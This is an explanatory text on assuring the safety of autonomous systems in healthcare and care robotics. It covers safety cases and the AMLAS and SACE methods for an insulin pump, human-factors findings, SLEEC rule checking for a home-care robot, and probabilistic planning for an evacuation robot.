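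A full safety case for the pump could contain hundreds of claims, and in ordinary prose readers easily lose track of which evidence supports which claim. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) presents the argument as a diagram. Rectangles contain goals, which are the claims. Parallelograms contain strategies, which explain how a claim breaks down into smaller ones. Circles contain solutions, which are items of evidence. Other shapes record context, assumptions and justifications.

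The table below shows part of the safety argument for the pump, with invented numbers. Blood sugar below 4 millimoles per litre (mmol/L) counts as low.

| Element | Content | Supports or qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | The pump is acceptably safe for controlling blood sugar on this ward | |
| Context 1 | Adults in intensive care with continuous blood sugar readings | Goal 1 |
| Strategy 1 | Argue separately about use inside and outside these conditions | Goal 1 |
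| Goal 2 | Inside them, the risk from every identified hazardous scenario is acceptably low | Strategy 1 |
| Goal 3 | Outside them, the patient remains acceptably safe | Strategy 1 |
| Goal 4 | The pump stops insulin in time to prevent at least 98% of falls below 4 mmol/L | Goal 2 |
| Assumption 1 | Sensor readings are within 10% of laboratory values | Goal 4 |
| Goal 5 | The prediction model detects at least 99% of these falls 30 minutes ahead | Goal 4 |
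| Solution 1 | The model detected all 299 falls in a test on new data | Goal 5 |

A reviewer can see that goal 5 alone does not establish goal 4. The motor also has to stop when the software sends the stop command, and half an hour has to be long enough for the insulin already in the blood to wear off. Each condition needs its own claim and evidence. In GSN, a diamond marks a part of the argument that has yet to be developed.

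A black square marks a point that needs a separate argument for confidence. The list of hazardous scenarios that goal 2 relies on should have one, because the list may be incomplete.

### AMLAS for the learned part

Goal 5 concerns software that learned its behaviour from data. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides a method for assuring such a component. At each of its six stages, engineers produce evidence and use it to fill in a ready-made GSN pattern.

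AMLAS mainly covers models that learn from labelled examples before use. The pump in the scenario keeps learning at the bedside, so tests done one day might not apply the next. Its engineers could avoid this problem by freezing the prediction model before use, so that it adapts to a patient only by taking that patient's recent readings as input.

| AMLAS stage | Output, besides the written argument | For the pump |
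|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the component | Predict low blood sugar early enough to stop insulin |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable requirements, and the results of checking that they are the right ones | Detect 99% of falls 30 minutes ahead, even if one reading is missing |
| 3. Data | Data requirements with a justification, three data sets, a log of how engineers produced them, and validation results | Records from patients like those on the ward |
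| 4. Learning | A trained model and its internal test results | The prediction model |
| 5. Verification | Results on data kept out of development | The test on 299 falls |
| 6. Deployment | The integrated component and its test results | The model running on the pump with its real sensor |

The stages are iterative, so if verification fails, engineers may go back to collect more data or rewrite a requirement. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a worked AMLAS safety case for a car's emergency braking, counts 34 pieces of safety evidence in the process. The paper covers only one component of the car.

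In the second stage, engineers must turn a clinical aim into something measurable in a model's output. Average error is not an adequate measure for the pump, because predicting too low a value gives the patient too little insulin and leaves blood sugar high for a while, while predicting too high a value may cause an overdose. AMLAS therefore requires performance measures linked to the harm, and robustness requirements for inputs that differ somewhat from the training data.

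The data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, where 93.6% of the training data came from men. A good overall score for such a model is weak evidence that it works well for women.

Sepsis raises the same problem for the pump. By the calculation used for the post drone's test flights, detecting all 299 falls supports a detection rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence. But if only 20 of those falls occurred in patients with sepsis, detecting all 20 would support a rate of only about 86% or higher for those patients, at the same confidence. The evidence would be weaker still if several falls came from the same patient, because the calculation assumes that the falls are independent.

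### AMLAS tried on patient records

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied the principles of AMLAS to the AI Clinician, software that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. Critics of the software's first evaluation had said that it seemed to have learned not to treat very ill patients.

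Festor and colleagues used expert opinion and published research to define four hazardous decisions, such as giving little or no treatment to a patient with very low blood pressure. They then retrained the software with a penalty for each one. In 984,269 recorded data points, human clinicians made one of these decisions 21,489 times. The original software recommended such decisions 20,079 times, and the retrained version did so 18,929 times, about 12% less often than the clinicians.

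This usefully demonstrates that engineers can turn a list of hazards into a change in a model, but it is weak evidence that the software is safer than a doctor. The counts come from the training data, whereas AMLAS verification is meant to use separate data. The penalties also covered the same four decisions that the researchers later counted, so the improvement is not evidence that the software is safer with respect to other hazards.

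Some of the clinicians' "hazardous" decisions may not have been mistakes. Clinicians gave little or no treatment for very low blood pressure at 54% of the data points where it occurred, and did so more often when patients were otherwise less ill. Festor and colleagues suggest that some doctors chose to tolerate it. The software was also evaluated without any patient receiving the doses it recommended.

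### SACE for the whole system

A pump could be dangerous even if its prediction model is good. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) covers the system around the model. The pump's safety argument follows a SACE pattern in treating use inside the stated conditions separately from use outside them. Each of SACE's eight stages also ends with a written argument.

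| SACE stage | Main output | For the pump |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | The system's autonomous capabilities, a checked model of its operating conditions, and operating scenarios | It may change the insulin rate for adults in intensive care, including during a shift change |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | A checked list, based on the system's decisions and interactions | A nurse stops the patient's feed, but the insulin continues |
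| 3. Safe operating concept | Rules for operation that would control the hazards | Reduce insulin when the feed stops |
| 4. Safety requirements | Checked requirements for the system and its parts | Detect a stopped feed within a minute |
| 5. Design | A reviewed and justified design at each level of detail | A data link between the feeding pump and the insulin pump |
| 6. Hazardous failures | Possible failures of that design, with measures against them | The link fails, so the pump sounds an alarm |
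| 7. Operation out of context | Ways to recognise the limits, cross them safely and reduce risk beyond them | Someone removes the sensor to take the patient for a scan |
| 8. Verification | A strategy and test results for the system and its parts | Trials of the complete pump with simulated patients |

The seventh stage is similar to a car's minimal risk condition, but a safe stop is harder to define for a drug infusion. Stopping insulin removes the immediate danger of an overdose, but blood sugar will rise over the following hours. A pump delivering a vasopressor could kill the patient by stopping abruptly, so its minimum risk strategy might be to keep the last safe rate and call a nurse.

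SACE covers work before deployment, so the hospital needs other methods for managing the pump once it is in use. It also covers one autonomous system at a time, though a patient might have several pumps giving drugs that affect each other. And it takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given, which leaves the hospital and its regulators to decide how many episodes of low blood sugar are acceptable.

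### What a study of the ward adds

Sujan and colleagues mapped the current process with the help of an anaesthetist, an intensive care nurse and a pharmacist, looked for ways each task could go wrong, and then mapped the process again with the new pump in use. They also interviewed ten other clinicians. Several of the problems they found would be hard to see from the pump's specification.

Handing over to a clinician is one difficulty for an autonomous insulin pump. The pump has to determine when to call for help, whom to alert, what information to send and how to send it. If it alerts the nurse only after it has lost control of the blood sugar, the nurse has little time to prepare. If it alerts the nurse too early, the nurse may leave another patient unnecessarily. An audible alarm reaches whoever is near the bed, while a text message might reach a doctor elsewhere who can change the prescription.

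More warnings do not always make care safer. Melton, Timmons and colleagues (2019) report both a benefit and a drawback in *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*. One nurse interviewed for *Nurses’ Experiences With Artificial Intelligence* described a pump that caught a dosing mistake before it reached the patient, so nurses have reason to value these warnings as well as resent them.

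A prediction model can meet its target and still produce too many alarms. Suppose a ward has 12 insulin pumps, each making one prediction an hour, and a real fall in blood glucose follows 1% of the predictions, or about three a day. If the model detects 99% of these falls but also gives a false alarm on 5% of the other predictions, nurses will hear about 14 false alarms a day. Roughly five in every six alarms will be false.

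The study also found nurses doing necessary work that the protocol doesn't allow. They sometimes gave a drug before a doctor had prescribed it, then chased the doctor for the prescription. This depended on the drug's risk, how urgently it was needed and whether a doctor was available. A pump that wouldn't start without an electronic prescription would follow the protocol, but could delay urgent insulin or push nurses into a new workaround. Sujan and colleagues suggest a manual override, with reminders to the doctor to complete the prescription. An override is also a hazard, because a nurse could use it to bypass a check that had correctly detected a wrong drug. The interviews can't show how often either problem would harm someone.

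Much of this resembles Suchman's photocopier, whose sensors missed most of what users said and did. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives the example of software that lacks a full record of a patient's fluids and recommends more, although the clinician can see that the patient is already waterlogged. The nurses interviewed for *Potential uses of AI for perioperative nursing handoffs* stressed that being at the bedside let them detect complications quickly. If a self-adjusting pump gives nurses fewer reasons to visit, they may miss problems that have nothing to do with insulin.

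Nurses may also come to trust the pump too much. Sujan and colleagues cite a study in which drivers were trained on the limits of an automated car but still came to rely on it within a week, and spent most of their time reading or on their phones. In their pump scenario, the software fails to recognise that a patient with sepsis needs tighter control than usual. They propose that the pump explain its decisions and that nurses learn its likely mistakes, but they acknowledge that the evidence for such remedies is far from clear.

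Practice also matters, though perhaps more for mental skills than for the manual skills that Bainbridge described as fading. In a simulator study of 16 airline pilots, also cited by Sujan and colleagues, the pilots' manual control remained mostly intact, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as tracking their position without a map display. By analogy, a nurse might remember how to set a pump by hand but become slower at judging the right rate.

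These findings change the claims in the safety case and the evidence for them.

| Original claim | Revised claim | New evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An alarm sounds when the pump can't control blood sugar | A nurse can respond in time and has the information to take over | Timed exercises during busy shifts |
| Insulin starts only with an electronic prescription | Urgent insulin can start safely on a doctor's spoken order | Observation of current practice, and a review of overrides |
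| A nurse supervises the dose | A nurse notices a wrong dose after weeks of correct ones | Simulations with deliberate errors |
| Nurses know how to operate the pump | Nurses recognise when it is outside its limits and can choose a rate themselves | Tests of judgement, repeated after months of use |

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* shows how a hospital could run the third of these tests. Clinicians in a physical simulation received safe and unsafe recommendations from software. An independent panel had checked that the unsafe ones were inappropriate. The study also describes a difficulty that training can't remove. Software that improves on current care will sometimes disagree with a good clinician, who then has to decide, possibly without an explanation, whether the advice is better or harmful.

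In *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) reviewed 22 projects funded through York's assurance programme, seven of them in health and social care. Only one, on software for ambulance calls, had used a method for understanding the wider work system. Some others called themselves human-centred simply because their technology affected people. Preston and colleagues think the AI Clinician project could have examined its working environment at several AMLAS stages.

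*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* similarly finds that methods like AMLAS do not fully address how clinicians and software interact. AMLAS includes guidance to consider human oversight and automation bias when setting requirements, but none of its 17 activities requires a team to visit the ward and study people at work.

### DAISY and the approval of a clinician

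A hospital could avoid some of these problems by giving the machine less to do. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes DAISY, a proof-of-concept robot-assisted system for triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, in an emergency department. DAISY collects vital signs, personal details, reported symptoms and where in the body they occur. It then applies rules written by clinicians to suggest possible diagnoses, tests, simple treatments and referrals, and a clinician makes the final judgement.

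DAISY has less autonomy than the pump because nothing happens to the patient until a person acts on its advice. Its rules also make part of the safety case easier. A clinician can read a rule that recommends a heart test for chest pain and say whether it is right, an engineer can search for combinations of symptoms that no rule covers, and there is no training data to balance. SACE's questions about hazards and the surroundings still apply, since a correct rule leads to bad advice if a frightened patient describes the wrong symptom.

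A clinician's approval is not a reliable check on DAISY's suggestions, because if DAISY leaves out the correct diagnosis, the clinician may not think of it, much like the undersea operator who saw only two of six valves. The hospital trust's clinicians helped to develop DAISY because of growing pressure on admission times, and the same pressure leaves them less time to question its suggestions. The safety case therefore needs trials that measure how often busy clinicians notice when DAISY omits something important.

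Farrell and colleagues' report from a 2024 workshop draws on 11 case studies and gives a good picture of the evidence engineers can now produce. In a project on a robot arm for removing space debris, for example, researchers formalised 20 requirements, checked them mathematically, and showed that runtime monitors detected deliberately introduced faults. But the limits of real hardware caused problems for some requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation. A pump tested only on simulated patients could have the same problem.

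Farrell and colleagues conclude that the assurance of autonomous systems remains unresolved. They give some of the same reasons as Topcu and colleagues, such as unpredictable surroundings, and add the difficulty of producing enough evidence for certification and public confidence. They also note that rule-based systems are often easier to verify, while learned ones usually cope better with large problems. DAISY and the pump are on opposite sides of this trade-off. Neither system yet has the evidence that would matter most to a hospital, a record of patient outcomes over months of ordinary use.

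### From safety to ethics

A pump could meet its safety target and still be unacceptable. It might cause fewer episodes of low blood sugar overall but more among women. Or it might work equally well for everyone, but the hospital might use it to justify removing nurses whom patients wanted nearby.

Porter and colleagues (2024) extended the form of a safety case to ethical questions in *A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems*. The top claim is that using a particular system in a particular setting is ethically acceptable. The supporting arguments concern the system's benefits, its harms, respect for human autonomy, and whether the benefits and burdens fall fairly on the people affected. Transparency supports all four. Human autonomy here means self-government, so a pump that is more autonomous in the engineering sense could leave a patient with less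 control over their own care. A sedated patient can't object to the pump's decisions, so the hospital would have to explain who can object for them.

This fills a gap in SACE, because people need some account of fairness and consent before they can say what "sufficiently safe" means. The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument of Habli and colleagues (2025) places the technical arguments about a system and its AI within a wider case that includes ethical and social questions. For the pump, the kidney model's lack of data on women would then count against a claim about fairness as well as one about accuracy.

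Accountability is harder to fit into such a diagram. *Artificial intelligence in health care* uses sepsis treatment software as an example to argue that clinical AI disrupts the usual ways of assigning blame and assuring safety. A nurse who is nominally supervising the pump but can't tell why it changed the dose could become a moral crumple zone, like the operator in Tempe. Labelling the nurse as responsible in the diagram would not give the nurse more control. An ethics argument also can't settle a disagreement about values. It can show that the hospital accepted more false alarms to prevent more overdoses, but a nurse or patient may still think that was the wrong choice.

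### Documents, doubts and understanding

*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* lists several criticisms of safety cases: a lack of guidance on building a good argument, difficulty in expressing uncertainty, dependence on the regulatory culture, and confirmation bias. For example, an engineer who starts with the claim that a pump is safe will naturally look for evidence that supports it.

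Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, adds that assurance can drift into producing documents. A team could complete all of AMLAS's paperwork without anyone being able to explain how the pump might hurt a patient. Software that drafts safety cases could make this worse by producing coherent text faster than people can think about it. Reviewers may also overestimate how well they understand a system until someone asks them to explain it step by step. Psychologists call this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.

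Assurance 2.0, a newer approach to safety cases, tries to counter confirmation bias by making people look for defeaters. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, or to doubt that the evidence supports it. A reviewer of the pump's argument might raise these:

- Most of the 299 falls came from patients without sepsis. The team can collect more data or exclude patients with sepsis.
- A glucose drip in the same line could contaminate the blood sample and make the reading too high. This threatens assumption 1, so the team has to test the arrangement or change it.
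- Nurses who hear five false alarms for every real one may silence them unread. The team can observe the ward, and record whatever doubt remains.

How well the search for defeaters works depends on who does it. The pump's designers might list and resolve twenty minor defeaters but miss the important one, which a night nurse could name in five minutes. The search therefore works best if the team includes people who use the equipment and have no stake in its approval.

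Bloomfield also proposes that assessors examine human understanding directly. An "Understanding Basis" would explain why the people making a decision understand enough to make it, and what could change their minds. Each participant would set out their own understanding of the system in a "Personal Understanding Statement" so that others could challenge it. For the pump, the senior nurse might explain what happens when the feed stops, and the engineer might explain why the test results may not apply to sepsis.

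The proposal is still in progress, and staff could still copy one another's statements to complete the file, which is the kind of failure it is meant to prevent. A hospital could make this less likely by asking the person who approves the pump to explain, without consulting the document, what the pump will do when someone removes the sensor for a scan.

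## Writing a care robot's social and legal rules so that software can check them

Engineers have to decide exactly what a care robot does when somebody refuses help, even if the hospital can argue that the robot respects patients' choices. They can record this decision as a SLEEC rule, a social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural requirement written in a restricted language that software can check.

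The main example is ALMI, a prototype robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. It has wheels and an arm. It can fetch the ingredients for a simple pasta dish, remind the user of each step, and call emergency support if the user is lying on the floor or there is a fire. Potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona helped define these tasks.

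Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, use ALMI to illustrate a process with five stages:

1. List the robot's capabilities.
2. Work out the rules with the people concerned.
3. Check the rules for faults such as conflicts.
4. Build the rules into the robot.
5. Verify that the design obeys them.

If a problem arises at any stage, the team may have to return to an earlier stage or cancel the project. Calinescu and colleagues consider cancellation a good outcome if the robot can't meet its rules.

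### From a principle to a rule

The list of capabilities covers what the robot can perceive and do. Some are events, which happen at a particular moment, such as HumanOnFloor. Others are measures, which the robot can look up when needed, such as the true-or-false value humanAssents. A capability can raise a new concern, as a camera does for privacy. Addressing a concern can also require a new capability, since a robot that recognises a fall needs some way to summon help.

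In the second stage, a group that should include ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, developers, regulators and users starts from general principles, such as respect for human autonomy, meaning self-government. A robot cannot sense self-government, so the group chooses something the robot can act on as a proxy for the principle. For ALMI, the proxy is the user's assent to a call for help, which the robot detects through speech recognition.

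The group then decides what the robot should do. When discussing a fall, a lawyer might raise the duty of care, an ethicist might raise the right to refuse help, and a user might describe slipping and only needing a hand up. An engineer can say which of these situations the robot could tell apart. Calinescu and colleagues publish three of the resulting rules.

| Rule | When | Then | Unless |
|---|---|---|---|
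| R1 | MealTime | InformUser within 10 minutes | userOccupied, in which case RemindLater |
| R2 | SmokeDetectorAlarm | CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes | |
| R3 | HumanOnFloor | CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes | not humanAssents, in which case no CallEmergencySupport for 4 minutes |

In R3, the fall is the trigger, the call is the response, and the deadline is four minutes. A rule can also have a guard, an extra condition on the trigger. *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a firefighting drone that must sound an alarm within two seconds if its camera starts recording and a person is nearby. The guard is the person's presence. An "otherwise" clause can add that the drone must fly home if it misses the deadline.

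The word "unless" can leave a rule incomplete. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024) discusses a robot that should open the curtains on request unless the user is undressed. In strict logic, this requires the robot to open them for a dressed user but lets it open them or leave them closed for an undressed one. To protect the user's privacy, the rule must also forbid opening them in that case. The complete rule makes a further exception, under which the robot does open the curtains if the undressed user is highly distressed. R3 also spells out its exception, so without assent the call is forbidden, not just optional.

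### A fall and a fire

R2 and R3 each seem reasonable, but the robot sometimes can't obey both. This can happen if the user falls and doesn't agree to a call, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later.

| Minute | What happens | Fall rule (R3) | Smoke rule (R2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The user falls and does not assent | Forbids a call until minute 4 | Does not apply yet |
| 1 | The smoke alarm sounds | Still forbids a call | Requires a call by minute 3 |
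| 3 | The robot has not called | Still forbids a call | The deadline passes |
| 4 | The ban ends | Allows a call | The robot has already broken the rule |

More generally, if the alarm sounds *s* minutes after the fall, R2 requires a call between minutes *s* and *s* + 2, while R3 forbids a call from minute 0 to minute 4. The robot can't obey both rules if *s* + 2 ≤ 4, that is, if the alarm sounds at most two minutes after the fall. If it sounds at minute 3, the robot can wait until just after minute 4 and still meet the minute-5 deadline.

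The paper's table of rules sets the ban at four minutes, but its explanation gives three. According to the explanation, the rules conflict whenever an alarm sounds within three minutes of the fall, but with a three-minute ban they would conflict only if it sounded within one minute.

Calinescu and colleagues propose shortening the ban to one minute. This removes the conflict for alarms that sound after the fall, because R2 always allows two minutes. But if the alarm sounds 90 seconds before the fall and the robot has not called yet, the robot has only 30 seconds left to call, all within the new ban.

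| Length of the ban | Conflict if the alarm follows the fall by | Conflict if the alarm precedes the fall by, with no call yet |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | Up to 2 minutes | Up to 2 minutes |
| 3 minutes | Up to 1 minute | Up to 2 minutes |
| 1 minute | None | 1 to 2 minutes |

The robot can avoid the remaining conflict by calling as soon as it hears the alarm, but R2 doesn't require it to call that soon. Lifting the ban whenever there is a fire would be a simpler repair.

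R3 has another fault. An unconscious person can't assent, so the rule forbids a call on their behalf during the first four minutes and never requires one afterwards. Calinescu and colleagues add a measure called userResponsive, which the robot could obtain by asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply. In the revised rule, R3', the ban applies only if the user is responsive and does not assent, and it lasts one minute.

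### Two checkers

The conflict between a fall and a fire involves only two rules, but the full ALMI rule set has 39 rules, which form 741 pairs. People are unlikely to check every pair by hand, and some faults appear only when three or more rules combine.

SLEEC-TK compares rules in pairs. It translates them into tock-CSP, a mathematical language that describes sequences of events and marks each unit of time with an event called a "tock". A model checker then searches for conflicts and redundancies. Getir Yaman and colleagues chose tock-CSP because it can also describe the robot's design, so the same tool can later compare the design with the rules.

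*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) presents LEGOS-SLEEC, a tool that translates the whole set of rules into logic and checks whether any timeline of events could satisfy certain conditions.

| Fault | Question for the software | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Can someone trigger this rule without the robot having to break a rule? If not, there is a conflict | After the same request, one rule says to open the curtains within 30 minutes and another forbids it for 40 |
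| Redundancy | Can the robot break this rule while obeying all the others? If not, the rule is redundant | A rule allows 30 minutes to open the curtains, but two others together require it within 20 |
| Insufficiency | Can something harmful happen while the robot obeys every rule? If so, the rules are insufficient | R1 lets the robot postpone a meal reminder, but none of the three rules requires it to deliver the reminder later |
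| Over-restrictiveness | Can the robot do something it needs to do while obeying every rule? If not, the rules are too restrictive | The robot should stay with a fallen user for 30 minutes, but must call support within 10 and leave within 15 minutes of the call |

To find conflicts that arise only in some circumstances, like the one between R2 and R3, the software also searches for a situation in which the robot has broken no rule so far but can't avoid breaking one next. The conflicts it finds are real, but it can miss some kinds, so an empty result does not prove that the robot will never face a conflict.

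People have to supply the harms and the necessary actions in the last two rows. If nobody mentions that the user might miss dinner, the software will not report R1 as insufficient.

When LEGOS-SLEEC finds a fault, it shows which parts of which rules cause it. Feng and colleagues tried the method on nine case studies, including ALMI, the hospital triage system DAISY and a drone that treats diseased trees. Eight people wrote 233 rules, in which the study found 62 issues. They were an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers. (A later paper on the tool, Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, puts the number of issues at 40 for what appears to be the same set of rules.)

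The study shows that people from several professions can write rules that look sensible but contain many faults. It is weaker evidence that outsiders could use the method, because all eight rule writers also co-wrote the paper, though they had not developed the checker.

The participants complained that the first version of the tool gave them too much information. Kolyakov and colleagues improved it and had a philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor each use the old version on some cases and the new one on others. For a conflict in the ALMI rules, for example, the old version displayed 15 measurements and the new one only the 3 that mattered. All four resolved problems faster with the new version, and the average time fell by about 43% for conflicts and 52% for insufficient rules.

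These percentages are only a rough guide, because four people took part and the cases differed between versions. Some of the time saved came from the new version completing words as people typed. The experiment did not test whether the repaired rules were better for the person living with the robot.

### Putting the rules into the robot

For the fourth stage, Calinescu and colleagues suggest training the robot on labelled examples of obeying and breaking the rules, such as falls with and without assent. They also propose guardrails, which are runtime monitors that block any action that would break a rule.

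The guardrail for a fall, as described, does not match R3'. It blocks the call unless the user assents, which, taken literally, would again leave an unconscious person without help. It also makes an exception for a smoke alarm, which is sensible but is not in the rule. An assessor would have to check both the guardrail and the rule it is based on.

In the fifth stage, engineers describe the robot's behaviour in a diagram language called RoboChart, and SLEEC-TK searches the resulting model for violations. In one example, the designers have mistakenly let the robot finish its current task before it responds to an emergency. The tool returns this sequence, in which each tock is one minute:

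- The robot tells the user that it is mealtime and starts to fetch ingredients.
- The user falls.
- Three minutes pass before the robot abandons the ingredients.
- Two more minutes pass before it has the user's assent and calls for help.

The call comes after five minutes and R3 allows only four, so the engineers have to change the design. But the search covers a model in which assent is simply true or false, so it can't show whether the real robot would hear the answer correctly in a noisy kitchen.

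### Enforcing rules at run time

De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues built a system that applies SLEEC rules while a robot is working (*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, 2026). Their example is a humanoid robot that guides patients with diabetes through exercises and meals in a rehabilitation centre. A separate program reads the robot's information about the patient, applies nine rules, and sends the robot instructions. Staff can change the rules without rewriting the rest of the robot's software.

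In 750 simulated situations, the program chose the expected action every time. It added an average delay of 76 milliseconds, which is negligible for a greeting or a reminder. In very large rule sets, the delay grew much faster than the number of clauses, but existing sets are far smaller. De Sanctis and colleagues also demonstrated one rule on a real humanoid robot, although that prototype could not yet enforce time limits, which the ALMI rules for falls and fires depend on.

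The score of 750 out of 750 means that the program followed the rules as written. The simulation supplied the facts about the patient, so it did not test the robot's perception. The expected answers came from the rules themselves, so the program could pass even if a rule was wrong.

The rule for training sessions illustrates the problem. If the patient is not exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute. The rule has three exceptions, in this order:

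1. If the patient did too few repetitions, encourage them.
2. If the robot has already encouraged them, ask what they want to do.
3. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, suspend the session and alert a nurse.

In this system, an exception applies only if the conditions before it are also true. A patient who finishes every repetition but hurts a knee gets the next exercise, because the first exception does not apply. Someone reading the rule in English would probably expect the nurse to come instead. De Sanctis and colleagues chose the order to keep the robot from interrupting sessions unnecessarily, and say that the robot's main program should handle severe problems.

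Calinescu and colleagues appear to read a chain of exceptions differently, giving priority to the last one whose condition is true. On that reading, the robot would alert the nurse. Two teams could therefore agree on a rule's wording and still build robots that treat the same injured patient differently.

People can also change their minds while the robot is working. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a system that is monitoring a patient's vital signs outdoors when the patient limits consent to partial tracking. Continuing would violate the new consent, but stopping would leave the monitoring goal unmet, so the system gets stuck. LEGOS-SLEEC can identify this conflict in advance, but people still have to decide whether the patient's refusal or the medical goal should prevail.

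### What happens to a refusal

Under R3', if a conscious user who has fallen says "don't call anyone", the robot must not call for one minute. After that, it may call without asking again, but it doesn't have to. Calinescu and colleagues chose one minute to make the fall rule fit with the smoke rule, not because anyone had judged that a refusal should count for that long.

The language encourages this result because it puts a time limit on every ban, so that no rule disables an action permanently. A designer could choose a longer limit, but "do not call until I say so" would need additional rules. The logic behind LEGOS-SLEEC also checks the exception at the moment of the trigger, so if the user refuses and then changes their mind after 20 seconds, the ban still lasts the full minute. Adding a rule to call immediately when the user asks for help would create a new conflict.

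Assent is also much simpler than self-government. Someone might refuse an ambulance because they fear moving to a care home, but accept help from a neighbour. Someone with a cognitive impairment might say no without realising that they have broken a hip. Another user might say yes only because the robot keeps asking. The measure humanAssents records none of this. A team could add measures for pain, confusion or the user's preferred contact, but it would need evidence that the robot can detect each one.

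Even the simple version of assent is hard to detect. In the SLEEC language, a measure such as humanAssents always has a value that can be read immediately, but a real robot has to reach the user, ask, wait and interpret the reply. "Not humanAssents" could therefore mean that the user refused, that the robot misheard, or that it has not asked yet. Suchman's photocopier had similar difficulty interpreting its users. For ALMI, an assessor could measure how often the robot correctly classifies replies from people speaking from the floor with a pan boiling nearby.

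The choice of people in the second stage affects all of this. Calinescu and colleagues want users and sociologists to take part, but the eight people who wrote the rules for Feng and colleagues' study included neither. De Sanctis and colleagues asked four outside experts to review their rules, all of them researchers in computing-related fields who had published on SLEEC methods. Those experts disagreed about a rule against sharing a patient's data without consent. Two thought it protected the patient's autonomy, in the sense of self-government, but the team adopted the view of another, who saw it as a legal requirement. Patients might have had a different concern, such as whether the robot would tell their family that they had skipped a meal.

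Getir Yaman and colleagues call the search for conflicts and redundancies "validation", but it can't show that the rules are right for the people who will live with them. For example, the rules could be consistent even if the robot never called for help after a fall and was never asked to. To find out whether R3' is acceptable, the team would need to ask people who have fallen at home, and those who care for them, what they would want to happen after the first minute.

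## An evacuation robot that uses a theory of group behaviour

The care robot ALMI follows rules drawn from social and legal norms while it helps one person at home. A rescue robot in a crowded building must also account for how strangers will respond when it asks them for help. *FormIDEAble* (Lestingi, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2026), written by a team of software engineers and social psychologists, proposes a way to plan such requests.

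In the example, a robot searching a disaster area finds someone who has fallen and cannot move. It can ask a nearby survivor to help or call a first responder, such as a paramedic. First responders are better at the job but scarce, and the survivor may refuse to help. The robot's autonomy in this method is limited to this choice, and other software handles seeing, moving and speaking.

### From group membership to a probability

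According to social identity theory, people have a personal identity and several social identities, which come from the groups they belong to. They tend to treat members of their own group more favourably, and the situation affects which group matters. *The IDEA of Us* (Gavidia-Calderon, Kordoni and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a software engineer whose street floods. She behaves towards her neighbours as a fellow survivor, though at a conference she would behave as a software engineer.

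Studies of emergencies have found that shared danger often turns strangers into a group in this sense, and that most of them help each other. A minority put their own safety first. A robot can't observe which kind of person it has met, so it relies on "identity markers", such as whether someone says "we" or "I".

The simulated people in the team's experiments don't speak, so the predictor uses the age, gender and cultural cluster of both the survivor and the fallen person to estimate the probability that the survivor will help. A cultural cluster is a group of countries with similar cultures. *Modelling social identification and helping in evacuation simulation* (2016) describes a simulator with a simpler rule, in which anyone without a shared identity heads straight for safety. In the simulator used here, the chance of helping depends on who the two people are. For example, a man has a 40%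 chance of helping an elderly woman from his own cluster.

### Choosing whom to ask

The predicted probability goes into a priced timed Markov decision process. This is a model in which the robot chooses some of the steps, people respond with assumed probabilities, and time and costs add up along the way. The software then looks for a strategy, a rule for choosing, that solves this problem:

minimise E[cost] subject to P(reach *G* with cost ≤ *B*) ≥ *p*

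*G* is the safety goal, such as someone reaching the fallen person. *B* is a limit, such as a maximum response time, and *p* is the lowest acceptable probability of meeting the goal within that limit. The quantity to minimise can differ from the one to limit, so a robot can use first responders as little as possible while keeping to a deadline.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The fallen person must have at least a 90% chance of getting help within five minutes, and the robot should call first responders as rarely as possible. A responder called at once has a 95% chance of arriving in time. The robot can instead ask a survivor, who always helps in time if they agree. If the survivor refuses, the robot has lost a minute, and a responder called then has only an 80% chance of arriving in time.

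If the survivor agrees with probability *q*, asking first succeeds with probability *q* + 0.8(1 − *q*), or 0.8 + 0.2*q*. This is at least 90% when *q* is at least 50%.

| Predicted *q* | Help in time if the robot asks first | Expected responder calls if it asks first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 94% | 0.3 | Ask the survivor |
| 50% | 90% | 0.5 | Ask the survivor |
| 40% | 88% | 0.6 | Call a responder (95%, one call) |

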